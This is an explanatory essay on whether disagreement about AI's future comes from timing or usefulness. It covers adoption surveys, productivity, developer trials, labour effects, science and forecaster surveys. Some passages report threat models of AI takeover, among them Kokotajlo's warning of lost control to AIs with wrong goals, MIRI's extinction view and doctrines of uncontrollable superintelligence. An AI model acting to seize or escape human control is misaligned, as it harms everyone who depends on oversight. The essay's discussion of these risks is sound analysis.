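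Narayanan partly agrees. In a July 2026 talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, he said his framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for instance because AI starts to improve itself. But he also said that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

### How much people use AI

Surveys of AI use in the United States give very different answers, depending on whom they ask and what they count.

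| What the survey measured | When | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI in any business function | December 2025 to May 2026 | 17% to 20% |
| The same | Second quarter of 2026 | Just over 21% |
| The same, with firms weighted by number of employees | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| Workers using generative AI for work | November 2025 | About 41% |
| People using generative AI at work or at home | May 2026 | 62% |
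| Share of all work hours in which people used generative AI | August 2024 | 0.5% to 3.5% |

The first row comes from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), and the second from a government paper that TechInformed describes. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* gives the weighted figure, which is higher because large firms use AI more. The figure for workers comes from Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026), and the figure for individuals comes from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the figure for hours.

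Most of these surveys count a firm or person as a user however little they use AI. Among firms that have adopted it, 57% use it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Hours of use would be a much better guide to economic effect, but the figure in the table is more than two years old. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, that amount of use would raise labour productivity by 0.125% to 0.875%, which implies that AI makes those hours about 25% more productive. LEAP's experts forecast that people will use AI in 18% of work hours by 2030. If the gain per hour stayed the same, the increase in use since 2024 would add around 0.7 percentage points a year to productivity growth, which is almost exactly Aghion and Bunel's median estimate.

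The share of firms using AI is rising steadily but not explosively. According to Allen, it grew by 68% in the year to September 2025. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that in November 2025 the Census Bureau changed its question from AI used in "producing goods or services" to AI used in any business function, so later figures aren't comparable with earlier ones. On the new question, the share rose from about 18% at the end of 2025 to just over 21% in the second quarter of 2026. Firms now predict their own use quite accurately. In late 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and about that many did. In the surveys up to May, between 20% and 23% expected to be using it six months later, so the share probably hasn't risen much since.

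### Productivity and revenue

Official productivity figures are consistent with almost any view of AI. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its estimate of yearly growth in American output per hour, over the current business cycle, from 2.0% to 2.2%. It also put growth in the third quarter of 2025 at an annual rate of 5.2%. The estimates changed mainly because people had worked fewer hours than the Bureau first thought, while estimated output stayed the same. The 0.2-point revision is nearly three times the 0.07 points a year that Acemoglu expects AI to add, so it would be hard to tell from these figures whether an effect that small exists. An extra three points a year would be hard to miss for long, but fast growth in one quarter could have many causes.

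AI companies' revenue has grown far faster than the number of firms using AI. Stanford HAI describes revenue growth at the leading companies in 2025 as historically fast, and the AI Futures Project's figures imply that the leading developer's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year. The share of American firms using AI rose by only about a sixth in the first half of 2026. Most of the added revenue must come from existing customers using AI more heavily, or from consumers and foreign firms. People who expect rapid change can reasonably say that surveys of firms miss this growth. But revenue measures what customers pay, and a firm may pay for AI for a year before finding out whether it helps.

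Some of generative AI's value doesn't appear in revenue or productivity figures. Stanford HAI estimates that by early 2026 it was worth $172 billion a year more to American users than they paid for it, a difference called consumer surplus.

### Trials with programmers

Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, most of which would take an hour or two, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. They expected AI to save time, but tasks took about 20% longer with it (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). The trial tested the tools of early 2025, so its result is weak evidence about today's tools.

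METR began a larger trial that August with newer tools, but in February 2026 it said the results were unreliable, mainly because many more developers had refused to take part rather than work without AI. *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved*, a blog post, gives the figures for 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, developers who had been in the first trial took 18% less time, and new recruits took 4% less. Both confidence intervals extended to a 9% slowdown. Between 30% and 50% of developers also held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the trial probably left out many of the tasks on which AI helps most. The 18% and 4% savings are equivalent to the uplifts of 1.2 and 1.04 in the AI Futures Project's model.

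The refusals suggest that AI helped more than the trial could measure, since people don't usually refuse to work without a tool they find useless. But the first trial showed that developers can badly misjudge how much AI helps them. Epoch AI studied the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and found that on a small but growing share of working days, a contributor produced what would take an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. However, AI models made those time estimates, and OpenAI's own programmers are among the people most likely to adopt AI early.

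### Early-career jobs

Two groups of economists have reached conflicting conclusions about young workers. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses American payroll records up to June 2026 to study workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Employment in this group was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of people the same age in less exposed occupations, compared with 15% lower a year earlier. The gap arose mainly because firms hired fewer young people, and experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

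About half of that gap comes from employment growth in the other occupations. After November 2022, employment of young people fell by about 11% in the exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the others, so the ratio between the two fell to about 0.81 of its earlier level (0.89 divided by 1.10). Brynjolfsson and colleagues think AI may have played a meaningful part, because the declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. But they don't claim that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before generative AI was in wide use, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in their payroll data.

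Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, found that chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or hours in Denmark. They linked surveys of chatbot use to official records and compared changes for adopters with changes for others. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, they could rule out average effects larger than 2% on either outcome. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, an earlier summary of the study, reports the same result for early-career jobs. However, employers did create new tasks, such as checking AI's output, and some adopters moved into better-paid occupations.

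Both studies may be right. The Danish results stop around the end of 2024, before coding agents were in wide use, while the American gap kept growing until mid-2026. Their methods could also produce different results from the same events. If firms throughout an industry hired fewer juniors because they expected AI to do the work, those that had adopted chatbots would look no different from those that hadn't. The American comparison between occupations would detect that drop in hiring, but also anything else that hurt those occupations.

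Both studies so far fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account of the speed of diffusion. Neither finds widespread job losses, though they cover at most the first three and a half years after ChatGPT's launch. But the American result is a warning that averages can hide a large change for one group.

### Science as a test case

In the autumn of 2026, AI found proofs that mathematicians had sought for generations, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Williams reported. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), published in September, reports a survey of 637 American and British scientists. They said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and nearly half used it every day. But about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk.

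People who expect fast change can point to the time scientists saved. A scientist who saves seven hours in a 40-hour week does the same work in 33 hours, and can get about a fifth more done by spending the saved time on similar work. The scientists said they spent most of the saved time on more research. The proofs also show how quickly AI can produce a discovery once it can do nearly all the work. According to Williams, independent mathematicians needed only a day to confirm the Riemann proof.

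People who expect slow change can point to laboratories' limited capacity to test ideas. Suppose a laboratory can test 100 hypotheses a year, and AI raises the number it comes up with from 100 to 120. It still tests only 100, so it gains only if its scientists can tell which 20 to leave out. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI helps researchers less in the laboratory than elsewhere. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million messages that scientists sent to ChatGPT and found that reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's use. Even so, 98% of the scientists they surveyed expected AI to speed up discovery in their field.

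The hours saved are only the scientists' own estimates, and METR's first trial showed how wrong such estimates can be. Google and OpenAI, which sell AI, also employ many of the researchers behind these two studies. But the backlog is an awkward finding for a company selling AI to science, which makes it a little more credible.

The proofs and the backlog are compatible because results are much easier to check in some fields than in others. A computer can check a proof written in Lean without a laboratory, a patient or a regulator. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* notes that science suits AI agents in some ways, since much of it already exists as text, databases and code, but identifies validation as the new bottleneck. Quality can be hard to check even when the work doesn't need a laboratory. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) reports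 that when AI agents tried open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

The two sides disagree about how long the backlog will last. Someone who expects much more capable AI soon may think it will design better experiments and run robotic laboratories, so that testing catches up. Kapoor and colleagues expect human and organisational change to determine the pace, but they don't treat the present rules as fixed. They ask whether computer simulations could replace some of the tests in clinical trials, which take years because of regulation and safety risks, and how regulators might work differently. If patients have to take a drug for two years before its effects show, the trial will last at least two years even if AI designed the drug. But better predictions could mean that fewer drugs fail, so finding a treatment would take fewer trials.

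## Which combinations of views do people hold, and what do they agree on?

In his July 2026 talk, Narayanan complained that people hear the word "normal" and assume they know what he and Kapoor mean by it. He said they are "not AI skeptics", and their essay treats AI as a transformative technology on the scale of the industrial revolution. Someone who knew only the essay's title would probably misplace them on the chart of timing and value. Other people are also easy to misplace, because they have changed their minds or have given a view on only one of the two questions.

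### Who holds which combination

Kokotajlo is the clearest example of someone who expects AGI to arrive soon and transform the world. He told Patel in November 2026 that unless AI companies slow down substantially, people will probably lose control within a couple of years to AIs with the wrong goals.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about superintelligence for decades, is much surer of what superintelligence would do than of when it will arrive. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, but would be only moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. They expect human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods. This view does not fit well on the chart because the vertical axis measures value, and extinction would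 be an enormous effect with no value.

In April 2025, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu told Patel that AGI was about three decades away, but they also expected the economy to end up doubling every year or two (growth of 41% to 100% a year). Erdil has since moved his AGI estimate much earlier.

It is harder to find someone who expects AGI soon but gradual effects from it. Narayanan comes closest, though he expects only the automation of tasks to come soon and thinks AGI is much further off. In a September 2026 note about an Anthropic chart of how far AI had automated the company's work, he predicted that automating every task in most cognitive jobs would cause no sudden break. He expects AI to take over anything that people understand well enough to specify as a task, while people do the work in between, which is essential but hard to formalise. His precedent is software. At many companies AI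 now writes nearly all the code, yet they still need programmers, they release products only moderately faster, and it is unclear how much their users have gained.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is the best candidate for someone who thinks AGI will come late and have modest effects. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) uses his statements from 2024 to illustrate the "replacement doctrine". Its supporters expect AI to do many human jobs without overturning the basic structure of the economy or the system of states, and most of them think AGI needs breakthroughs that are unlikely soon. They still generally expect AI to raise growth a great deal, so the effects they predict are modest only by comparison. Acemoglu's estimates are far lower, but they cover only ten years. The writer Cal Newport is definite about timing. He wrote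 in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (September 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI are not able to create superintelligent AI, which leaves open how valuable it would be if someone else did.

| Who, and when | Timing | Effect | Nearest combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | Superintelligence in 2027 | Greater than that of any earlier technology | Soon and transformative |
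| MIRI, 2025 | Anywhere from a year or two to about two decades | Human extinction, if built with today's methods | Transformative, at no particular date |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, April 2025 | AGI in about three decades | An economy that doubles every year or two | Later and transformative |
| Narayanan, July and September 2026 | AI does most well-specified tasks soon, AGI much later | On the scale of the industrial revolution, but gradual | Soon but gradual, if "soon" refers to tasks |
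| LeCun, 2024 | AGI needs new breakthroughs | Large benefits within a familiar economy | Later and fairly modest |
| Acemoglu, 2026 | No date; doubts that companies are building superintelligence | 0.55% more productivity over ten years | Modest, for the next decade only |

Almost no one predicts that AGI will arrive late and also be only modestly useful, probably because people who think it is far away have little reason to estimate what it will eventually be worth. Narayanan and Kapoor say that AGI reached by a gradual route is too distant to foresee or plan for.

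Amadori and colleagues instead group people by who or what they expect to end up in control. Besides the replacement doctrine, they describe a dominance doctrine, in which the first country or company to build superintelligence overpowers all others, and an extinction doctrine, in which nobody can control it. Supporters of dominance and extinction mostly fall in the same corner of the chart, since both expect superintelligence to arrive soon and change everything. The replacement doctrine, however, includes both LeCun and Dario Amodei, who expects dramatic progress within a few years and has written about doubling the human lifespan. Amadori and colleagues admit that many experts don't fit neatly into any of the three doctrines.

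### A long wait after AGI

A decade ago, people argued about whether AGI might be only 20 years away or would take more than a century. Now even many people who doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe expect AGI within ten years, and some think it already exists. In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra suspects that worried and unworried people still disagree so much because many of the unworried expect AGI very soon but think it will take a very long time to transform the real world.

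Researchers call the period between AGI and superintelligence the takeoff. Both ends of it are hard to define, so Cotra measures it by progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft. She imagines that in 2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in these fields, and asks how many years of progress, at the pace of the past 20 years, the fields would then make in each calendar year. She describes three kinds of answer:

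- **Fast takeoff.** AI improves itself through software alone for some months, while physical technology hardly changes. The resulting AI then needs only months, weeks or days to create technologies that would have taken people centuries.
- **Slow takeoff.** The feedback loop gets going only once machines have also taken over the physical side of AI, such as making chips. Progress speeds up more gradually, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years.
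- **No takeoff.** Automated science makes research modestly faster, or only stops it from slowing down.

Suppose three people all accept the 2028 date for AGI, but expect progress afterwards to run at 1.25, ten and 100 times the old pace. They would expect a century's worth of new technology by 2108, 2038 and 2029 respectively, so they agree about when AGI will arrive but differ by almost 80 years about when that technology will. The pace of progress after AGI also affects how dangerous a lead in AI would be. A country six months ahead of its rivals would have weapons centuries ahead of theirs in a fast takeoff, but only slightly better ones if there is no takeoff.

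Cotra offers no survey to show how common the unworried view is, and names nobody who holds it. She notes that people who expect AGI within a year or two tend to mean a milder version of it, so some of the long wait they expect between AGI and superintelligence may come from their definition. A stricter definition would make the wait look shorter.

Her own expectations are also disputed. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes her prediction that a vast population of superhuman AIs would develop technologies such as near-light-speed spacecraft a year or two after starting work. The paper calls for more thought about what building such things would take. An AI could design a Dyson sphere, a structure that surrounds a star to collect its energy, long before anyone had mined the material for it.

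### The "Common Ground" essay

*AI as Normal Technology* came out in April 2025, the same month as *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI automates AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. In September, Narayanan and Kapoor explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* why it is hard to find a middle ground between the two. Yet people from both sides looked for predictions about the next few years on which they strongly disagreed and couldn't find any.

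They tried for two days in July 2025, at a workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Kapoor attended, as did Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini. The failure surprised them all. Carlini then drafted Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* and revised it with Narayanan, Kapoor, Larsen, Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland until it represented all their views.

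Their main agreement is that AI will behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists. They define this as AI that can learn, adapt, work on its own and coordinate with other AIs at least as well as top humans, and that can do virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply. Until then, they expect that when AI takes over one task, the people who did it will probably be able to move to another, and that when it takes over one part of AI research, some other part will become the bottleneck. They also expect industries to hand over work slowly, as they come to trust AI and build the systems it needs.

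Both sides also agree that if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within the next ten years, the result would not be normal at all. Strong AGI would be better than people at switching to new tasks, so workers could no longer escape automation by changing what they do. *AI 2027* holds that AI might stop being normal somewhat before that point.

Both sides also accepted these predictions:

- By 2027 or 2028, a single AI might beat the best humans on every capability benchmark that the leading companies cited for their 2025 models.
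- At the end of 2029, AI might still be unable to reliably book a flight on an ordinary website.
- Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029. In early 2029 the world will look basically as it did in 2025, people will still do most jobs, and AI will not be able to discover new science independently.
- AI will be at least as important as the internet.

They also agree on a good deal of policy. Nobody yet knows how to train AI to reliably share people's values, so both sides oppose letting current AIs control critical systems on their own. They want outside audits, whistleblower protections, and governments with enough expertise to follow the industry. They think the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, but that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous.

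Some of this agreement is weaker than it looks. Two predictions are only that something is possible or would not be very surprising, and someone who gives an event a 20% chance can accept such a statement as easily as someone who gives it 60%. *AI 2027* also agreed "only barely" that strong AGI would not come before 2029. Its median dates at the time were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland.

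The remaining dispute was about whether a company can build strong AGI in a laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor think it can't, at least not by enlarging language models. They see AGI as a joint property of an AI and its environment, so they think an AI would have to learn from using its abilities in the real world, which limits how fast anyone can build AGI. They expect people to remain better than the best AI at many jobs for at least the next 50 years. *AI 2027* argues that today's models are already leading to strong AGI, and that progress will accelerate dramatically once AI fully automates AI research.

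A reader commenting on the essay points out a weakness in Narayanan and Kapoor's position. Even if AI needs real-world experience, it may be able to get a lot of it quickly from the sensors, websites and AI products already in use. It might also need only ten examples of a complicated travel booking rather than 10,000. If AI can learn a job from a few examples, the real world would slow its development much less than Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

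### How a definition can turn usefulness into timing

Strong AGI is defined as AI that can do every job, learns new ones at least as well as the best people and costs less than they do. It would be very hard to argue that such an AI, once widely used, would add only a tenth of a percentage point to growth. Acemoglu's estimate depends on AI changing less than 5% of tasks, and the bottleneck arguments depend on people still doing some essential tasks. The definition of strong AGI contradicts both assumptions, so anyone who expects AI to be only modestly useful must also expect strong AGI to be far off. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, and say that if strong AGI is developed and deployed within a decade, their view will have failed or stopped being useful.

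Whether two people seem to disagree about when AI will arrive or about how useful it will be can depend on which kind of AI they are asked about. Suppose one person gives explosive growth by 2040 a 45% chance, and another gives it 4.5%. If asked about strong AGI in wide use, they might agree that it would be 90% likely to cause explosive growth, but put the chance of having it in time at 50% and 5%. They would then seem to disagree only about timing. If asked about AI that passes professional exams, the same two people, with their views unchanged, might both be 90% sure of having it in time, but put the chance that explosive growth follows at 50% and 5%. They would then seem to disagree only about usefulness.

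LEAP's definition of AGI falls between these two because it leaves out physical work. Someone could expect AGI in that sense by 2035 and still expect modest growth, because building sites, farms and laboratories would hold the economy back, as Jones and Tonetti's figures suggest. The view in the chart's "soon and modest" corner is therefore reasonable under LEAP's definition, but almost impossible to hold under the essay's.

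Even under the strictest definition of AGI, the two sides can disagree about how useful it will be. The agreement in the essay covers strong AGI that companies have developed and deployed, so it applies only if laws, liability and public resistance have not kept the AI out of use. If a company built such an AI in 2030 and governments forbade it to practise medicine or law, the two sides could disagree for years about how much difference it would make.

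### The shared predictions in late 2026

Kokotajlo and his colleagues have already dropped one of the predictions the two groups shared, and now think strong AGI could well arrive before 2028. Narayanan and Kapoor still hold that prediction, so the groups now disagree strongly about the next two years. The workshop's participants had failed to find such a disagreement.

The prediction that AI would not independently discover new science by early 2029 already looks doubtful, though how doubtful depends on what "independently" means. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying of the Riemann proof that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that human researchers still choose the problems and supply the initial strategies. They may not need to be experts, though, since the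 same article describes a 16-year-old school student who used AI on her laptop to solve some of the autumn's combinatorial conjectures.

OpenAI's bulk release of mathematics papers in October came closer to independent discovery. In *New Math from OpenAI*, published that month, Zvi Mowshowitz reported that the company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. If independence means solving an open problem that a person has only stated, the prediction was wrong about mathematics by more than two years. It still stands if independence also means choosing a worthwhile question and recognising what the answer means. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, also quoted by McBurnett, said of the Riemann hypothesis that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". The prediction also stands for sciences that depend on experiments, where laboratories remain a bottleneck.

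Forecasters were also surprised. In Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky notes that a week before the announcement they still expected a proof around 2035.

The picture of AI as a normal technology before strong AGI has held up better, but not perfectly. People still do most jobs, as the essay predicted. But it also predicted that AI would not work on its own for long periods, and AI can now finish week-long software tasks. The essay also said that automating parts of AI research would not speed it up dramatically. METR's estimate of a doubling in speed at Anthropic may count against that claim, though whether a doubling is dramatic is debatable. A further doubling would be hard to reconcile with the essay.

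### What Dan Williams thinks sceptics should accept

*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026), published two days after Alpöge's announcement, sets out how much of the case for superintelligence a sceptic should concede. Dan Williams, who is broadly sympathetic to scepticism, divides what he calls the "superintelligence perspective" into three claims. For each, he separates the direction of the predicted change from its speed and scale.

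| Subject of the claim | Direction, which he thinks sceptics should accept | Speed and scale, which they can dispute |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | AI will increasingly do the work of improving AI | It will do most of that work within a few years and speed up progress dramatically |
| Superintelligence | AI will become more capable than people | It will soon far exceed the best people at virtually every cognitive task |
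| Transformation | Such AI will change the world profoundly | It will fit a century of technological progress into about a decade |

Williams also thinks sceptics should stop denying that AI can do things it already does and not assume that human abilities depend on something no machine could reproduce. He doubts the predicted speed and scale of change partly because it would be the largest and fastest in human history, and extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. But he knows of no argument that conclusively refutes these predictions, and he notes that people who expected rapid progress have often forecast AI's abilities better than their critics. He therefore thinks sceptics must allow that the whole perspective might be right, and that this possibility should weigh heavily in what societies decide to do.

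Williams says the strongest sceptical arguments don't dispute where AI is heading, but some serious ones do. Narayanan, whom Williams counts among the responsible sceptics, thinks AI that improves itself would not necessarily become superintelligent, however long it had, because the main bottlenecks are outside the AI. Acemoglu also questions the direction, because he suspects companies are building "distorted intelligence". If either is right, the second claim is wrong about where AI is heading as well as how fast. On Williams's view, a government that doesn't expect superintelligence until 2060 still has to prepare for it, but has decades to do so.

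## Which matters more to the disagreement, timing or usefulness?

Cunningham, who compiled the 14 forecasts of how much AI will add to growth, thinks they differ mainly because forecasters expect AI to improve at different rates. He concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, published in March 2026, Karger and colleagues quote this conclusion but think economists disagree mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about whether it will exist.

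The answer affects what kind of evidence could narrow the gap between forecasts. A model that could plainly do most office work would settle much of the argument about growth if Cunningham is right. But if Karger and colleagues are right, economists could agree on what the model can do and still disagree about growth.

### The case for timing

Cunningham considered three economic questions that might divide forecasters: how much AI affects the economy now, how fast it will spread, and how easily its services can replace people's. He thinks the future pace of AI progress explains more of the disagreement than any of these. The published forecasts seem to support him. Acemoglu's forecast of 0.07 points a year depends on AI changing less than 5% of tasks within a decade, while Korinek and Suh's 18 points depend on AI that can do every task within 20 years. Karger and colleagues accept that sceptics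 and optimists can share the same economic theory while expecting very different AI.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, describes the dispute in terms of timing: "We really do expect AI to advance much faster than they do." The reply predicts that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years, and that this will produce models that can do the things Narayanan and Kapoor assume AI can't.

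Published forecasts are weak evidence on this question, because each forecaster chose both an assumption about AI and a method for estimating growth from it. Acemoglu's estimate doesn't include a growth rate for a world in which AI can do every task. If he would estimate 3% for that world, he disagrees with Korinek and Suh about the economics as well as about AI, but readers couldn't tell that from the two published numbers.

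Forecasts can also differ a lot when forecasters agree about what AI can do. In his article for AI Frontiers, Shenk compares Goldman Sachs, which expects AI to add 1.5 points a year to productivity growth, with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose models give barely more than 0.5. Both think AI does useful work, but the OECD's economists expect regulation, licensing and liability to delay its adoption, whereas Goldman Sachs expects firms to invest in whatever earns a profit. Economics alone accounts for this threefold difference, though it is small compared with the 400-fold range in Cunningham's list.

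### The survey by Karger and colleagues

To separate timing from usefulness, Karger and colleagues asked all respondents to forecast growth under the same assumptions about AI. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy research), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The survey took eight hours on average, and the researchers paid economists and AI experts $100 an hour.

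Only about 3% of the 4,866 invited experts completed the survey. The 69 economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers gave extra weight to answers from underrepresented kinds of economist. Only two of the 69 came from a list of especially well-known economists, which included Nobel laureates.

Respondents read descriptions of three scenarios and gave the probability that each would best match AI at the end of 2030. These probabilities are part of a person's AI timeline.

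| Scenario | Some of what AI can do by the end of 2030 | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day; unload a dishwasher in some homes | 38.6% |
| Moderate | Almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days; drive anywhere a person can | 47.4% |
| Rapid | Outdo all freelance programmers, paralegals and clerical workers; cut years of research to months or days; help in any home or factory | 14.0% |

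AI counted as having an ability only if it could perform as cheaply and reliably as people. The researchers also told respondents that the scenarios described what AI could do, and that regulation, social norms or integration work might delay its use.

Economists gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress. Yet their median forecast for US economic growth was 2.5% a year, barely above the 2.4% of the previous five years. The table below gives each group's median forecasts.

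| Group | Average chance of rapid progress | Growth in 2025–29 | The same, if progress is rapid | Growth in 2045–49 | The same, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 16% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 13% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 18% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The economists and the AI experts gave almost the same odds of rapid progress, but very different forecasts of economic growth if it happened. An economy doubles in 20 years at 3.5% annual growth and in a little over 13 at 5.3%. Since both groups were assuming the same scenario, they differ here about usefulness.

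No group expected explosive growth near 30%, even in the rapid scenario, where AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. In GATE, Epoch AI's model, growth passes 30% once AI can do 50% to 70% of tasks. An economist who forecasts 3.5% growth in the rapid scenario must therefore reject much of GATE's economics, as well as its dates.

The economists forecast modest growth but large changes in work and wealth. If AI progress is rapid, the median economist expects the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one to fall from about 62% to 55% by 2050. That share was last below 60% in the 1960s. The richest tenth of households would own 80% of the country's wealth, up from 71% in 2023. They last owned that much in 1939.

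### The reasons respondents gave

Economists most often explained their modest growth forecasts by saying that AI would spread slowly and unevenly. They compared AI to electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity. Cunningham had doubted that the speed of AI's spread was the main source of disagreement.

Other economists expected an ageing population, lower immigration, trade wars and climate change to cancel out some of AI's gains. Some pointed to shortages of energy and chips, and one wrote that power plants and robots would have to be built first. Several doubted that a rich country could sustain growth above 10%, because none ever has. Some thought rapid progress could reduce growth by causing social unrest, a mass exit from work or a catastrophe.

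Slow diffusion explains the forecasts for the 2020s better than it explains those for the late 2040s. If AI surpassed people at most tasks by the end of 2030, firms would have about 15 years to adopt it before 2045. But the median economist's forecast for the rapid scenario rises only from 3.3% to 3.5% between the two periods. Either economists also expect lasting obstacles, or they did not fully accept the scenario they were asked to assume.

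The Forecasting Research Institute's summary, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, reports the reasoning of the fifth of respondents with the highest growth forecasts for 2030. Some expected scientific breakthroughs to outweigh every obstacle. Others doubted that American GDP would still be a useful measure, because nobody knows whether it would include economic activity in space or whether the United States would still exist.

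### How the variance decomposition works

To measure how much each kind of disagreement contributes to the spread of forecasts, Karger and colleagues combined the economists' forecasts into one distribution and divided its variance into four parts. This extends the method that separates disagreement among forecasters from each forecaster's own uncertainty.

Let Y be the growth rate, R the scenario that happens, and I a forecaster chosen at random. The researchers merged the slow and moderate scenarios, so R is either "rapid" or "not rapid". With E for an average and Var for a variance, the formula is

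Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | R, I)] + E[Var(E[Y | R, I] | R)] + E[Var(E[Y | R] | I)] + Var(E[E[Y | R] | I]).

In the order of the formula, the four parts are:

- **Uncertainty about effects:** how unsure each forecaster is about growth, even when told which scenario has happened.
- **Disagreement about effects:** how far apart forecasters' expected growth rates are when they all assume the same scenario.
- **Uncertainty about progress:** how unsure each forecaster is about which scenario will happen.
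- **Disagreement about progress:** how far apart forecasters' odds of rapid progress are, scaled by how much rapid progress would change growth.

Karger and colleagues illustrate the method with two imaginary forecasters. Forecaster A gives rapid progress a 40% chance, and expects growth of 8% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. Forecaster B gives rapid progress a 10% chance, and expects growth of 6% if it happens and 2.4% if it doesn't. Each forecaster's growth forecast has a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points in the rapid scenario and 0.6 otherwise.

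Forecaster A puts the odds of rapid progress at 40% and B puts them at 10%. Each is 15 points from the average of 25%, so the variance of the odds is 0.15², or 0.0225. Because A's odds are four times B's, A's growth forecast gets four times the weight in the rapid-progress scenario, and the pooled growth rate there is 7.6%. Without rapid progress it is 2.24%, which is 5.36 points lower. Disagreement about progress therefore contributes 0.0225 × 5.36², or 0.65, to a total variance of 6.05.

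Disagreement about effects contributes only 0.19 in this example. A and B have fairly similar ideas of what rapid progress would do, but very different ideas of how likely it is. Cunningham's description would fit them well, but the last column shows that it doesn't fit the real economists.

| Part of the variance | Forecasters A and B | Economists' growth forecasts for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about effects | 7.8% | 78.7% |
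| Disagreement about effects | 3.1% | 16.1% |
| Uncertainty about progress | 78% | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about progress | 11% | 0.3% |

Among the economists, disagreement about effects contributes about 50 times as much to the variance as disagreement about progress. The researchers repeated the calculation for all four groups, for 2030 and 2050, and for growth, unemployment, household income, wealth inequality and the share of adults in the labour force. Disagreement about progress never accounted for more than 1% of the variance. The largest share due to disagreement about effects was 62%, among AI experts forecasting the labour force in 2050.

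A simpler comparison gives the same impression. Economists who gave rapid progress an above-median probability had slightly higher growth forecasts overall than the other half, but the two groups' forecasts overlapped a great deal.

Most of the variance comes from each economist's own uncertainty rather than from disagreement between economists. If progress is rapid, the median economist's 80% range for annual growth in the late 2040s runs from 1% to 7%. At 1%, AI has made no visible difference to growth, and at 7%, the economy doubles about every ten years. Two economists who both gave this range would agree with each other, but both would be very unsure how fast the economy will grow.

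### Why timing matters more to people who expect large effects

Disagreement about progress contributes so little because economists expect rapid progress to add only about one percentage point to growth. The contribution is roughly

(spread of the forecasters' odds × gap in growth between the scenarios)².

The following calculations are not in the study but use the survey's figures. The economists' odds have a standard deviation of about 0.1, and the gap is about one point, so disagreement about progress contributes about 0.01 to a total variance of 2.2. If everyone expected a gap of 20 points, the same differences in odds would contribute 4, which is 11 times the 0.36 that disagreement about effects contributes in the survey. The two kinds of disagreement would contribute equally at a gap of about six points.

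Even with a gap of 20 points, disagreement about progress would account for only about 8% of the total. The total would rise to around 50, mostly because each forecaster would be unsure whether growth would be ordinary or extraordinary.

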